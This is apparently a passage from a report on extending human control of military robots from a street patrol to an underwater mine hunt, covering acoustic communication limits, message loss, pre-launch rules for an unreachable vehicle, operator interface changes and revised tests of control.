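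Some of these changes are easy to overlook because the software would accept the old definition. Suppose UUV 1 marks a suspected mine, and UUV 2 must stay at least 20 metres away from it. If the marked position could be 15 metres off, UUV 2 might pass 5 metres from the mine while its software recorded a safe distance. The developer should add the error to the limit, so UUV 2 stays at least 35 metres from the marked position.

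A concept can also be reused with a different value. On the street, permission to enter a house lapsed after five minutes because the family might return. An underwater vehicle could need 20 minutes to get back to a suspected mine, so permission with the same limit would lapse before it arrived. The commander might allow 30 minutes if the crew keeps divers and other vessels out of the area.

### When nobody can answer

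The patrol's robots can normally ask for permission by radio, but radio works poorly underwater. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) notes that radio signals at the usual frequencies penetrate only a few centimetres of water. Sound travels much further, so underwater vehicles use acoustic modems, whose links are slow and unreliable. NATO's JANUS standard gives vehicles from different makers a common acoustic signal for making contact and coordinating, but it does not define a complete network.

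On the street, UGV 2 agreed to report a possibly hostile person within ten seconds and send a picture. Suppose UUV 1 made the same agreement about mines, and its acoustic link carried 1,000 bits per second. A 100-kilobyte picture (800,000 bits) would take more than 13 minutes to send. A 200-bit message with only the object's type and position would take 0.2 seconds to send and about 2 seconds to travel 3 kilometres. The agreement therefore has to require the short message first and the picture later.

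Messages may also disappear. If each one has a 70% chance of arriving, an order and its acceptance both get through only 49% of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

A HATCL query needs three messages, the question, the answer and "Understood", so it succeeds about 34% of the time. If each attempt is independent, trying an order up to three times raises the chance of success to

1 − (1 − 0.49)³ ≈ 0.87

Repeating a message does not help if the vehicle is out of range, and it cannot confirm to both sides that they have an agreement. UUV 1 has no evidence that its acceptance reached the ship unless the ship confirms it, and the ship then has no evidence that its confirmation arrived, and so on. This is the two generals' problem, which computer scientists have proved no number of messages over an unreliable link can solve. The crew should therefore make the important agreements on deck, where the connection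 is reliable and people can check what the vehicle has stored.

Every message in SAIL passes through one central server, which adds another difficulty. Haije and colleagues suggest letting each part of the team's software act as a server, so that members within range of each other could keep working together. That would help UUV 1 and UUV 2 when they are close together, but not a vehicle on its own.

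The patrol's rule for unanswered questions would also fail in the mine hunt. UGV 1 leaves a house if nobody answers within 60 seconds, which works because it usually gets an answer. UUV 1 normally gets none, so it would ask about every suspected mine and leave without a useful record, even though its software had followed the rule correctly. Letting it continue without an answer would be worse if the next step was to destroy the object.

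The commander could instead set these rules before launch:

- If UUV 1 finds a suspected mine, it records a picture and the position, keeps its distance and continues the search.
- It may not touch or destroy anything until the commander has seen the picture and given permission for that object.
- After lanes 2 and 4, it goes to a meeting point, where USV 3 collects its data and passes on new orders.
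- If it misses a meeting, the crew treats every lane since its last report as unsearched.
- If its position error exceeds 15 metres, it surfaces to get a new satellite position.

These rules apply to the crew too, because UUV 1 can report only if they have sent USV 3 to the right place on time. If each meeting takes 5 minutes, two meetings extend the mission to 142 minutes. At most three fit before the deadline, since a fourth would extend it to 152 minutes. The commander may therefore go 44 minutes without news.

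A vehicle can sometimes improve its own connection by moving. In Cosimo and colleagues' sea trial with three vehicles off La Spezia in Italy, changing depth measurably improved reception at a distance of about 1 kilometre but made almost no difference closer in. They describe an earlier experiment in Norwegian waters in which vehicles detected a lost link and moved to restore it. This would be useful to the mine hunters, but if UUV 1 left its lane to regain contact, it could leave a gap in the search. The commander should decide beforehand when regaining contact justifies that gap, and the vehicle should record where it left the lane.

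### Retraining the operator and repeating the tests

An operator from the patrol would already know how to call a play and set its limits, but not how to tell a mine from a rock on a sonar picture. Their experience could even mislead them, because on the street they learned to wait for a robot to ask when it was unsure. At sea, they have to anticipate the vehicle's questions and answer them before launch.

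The screen may also need to change. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* reports that, in an evaluation of a task manager for uncrewed vehicles, important details were too hard to reach. The designers kept all its functions but moved those details to the top level so that operators would not have to open each task to find them. Quick access matters even more during a five-minute meeting, when an operator who has to search for the position error may run out of time to correct the plan.

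The street test's main measure of control, whether soldiers stop a robot within 60 seconds, does not work for a vehicle that no stop command can reach. A new test would have to measure how well people control the vehicle beforehand. Crews could write the rules for a simulated search, and researchers could then introduce a diver, a drifting net or a missed meeting while the vehicle is out of contact. The commander would say what the vehicle should do in each situation before learning what it did. A mismatch would show that the rules had failed to express the commander's intentions, and any attempt to destroy an object without permission would fail the whole test.

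Engineers could reuse some of the automated tests from the street mission, such as those for the software that blocks forbidden commands. But they would have to rerun them on the underwater vehicle, because its anchors are new and a correct block does nothing if it is connected to the wrong command.
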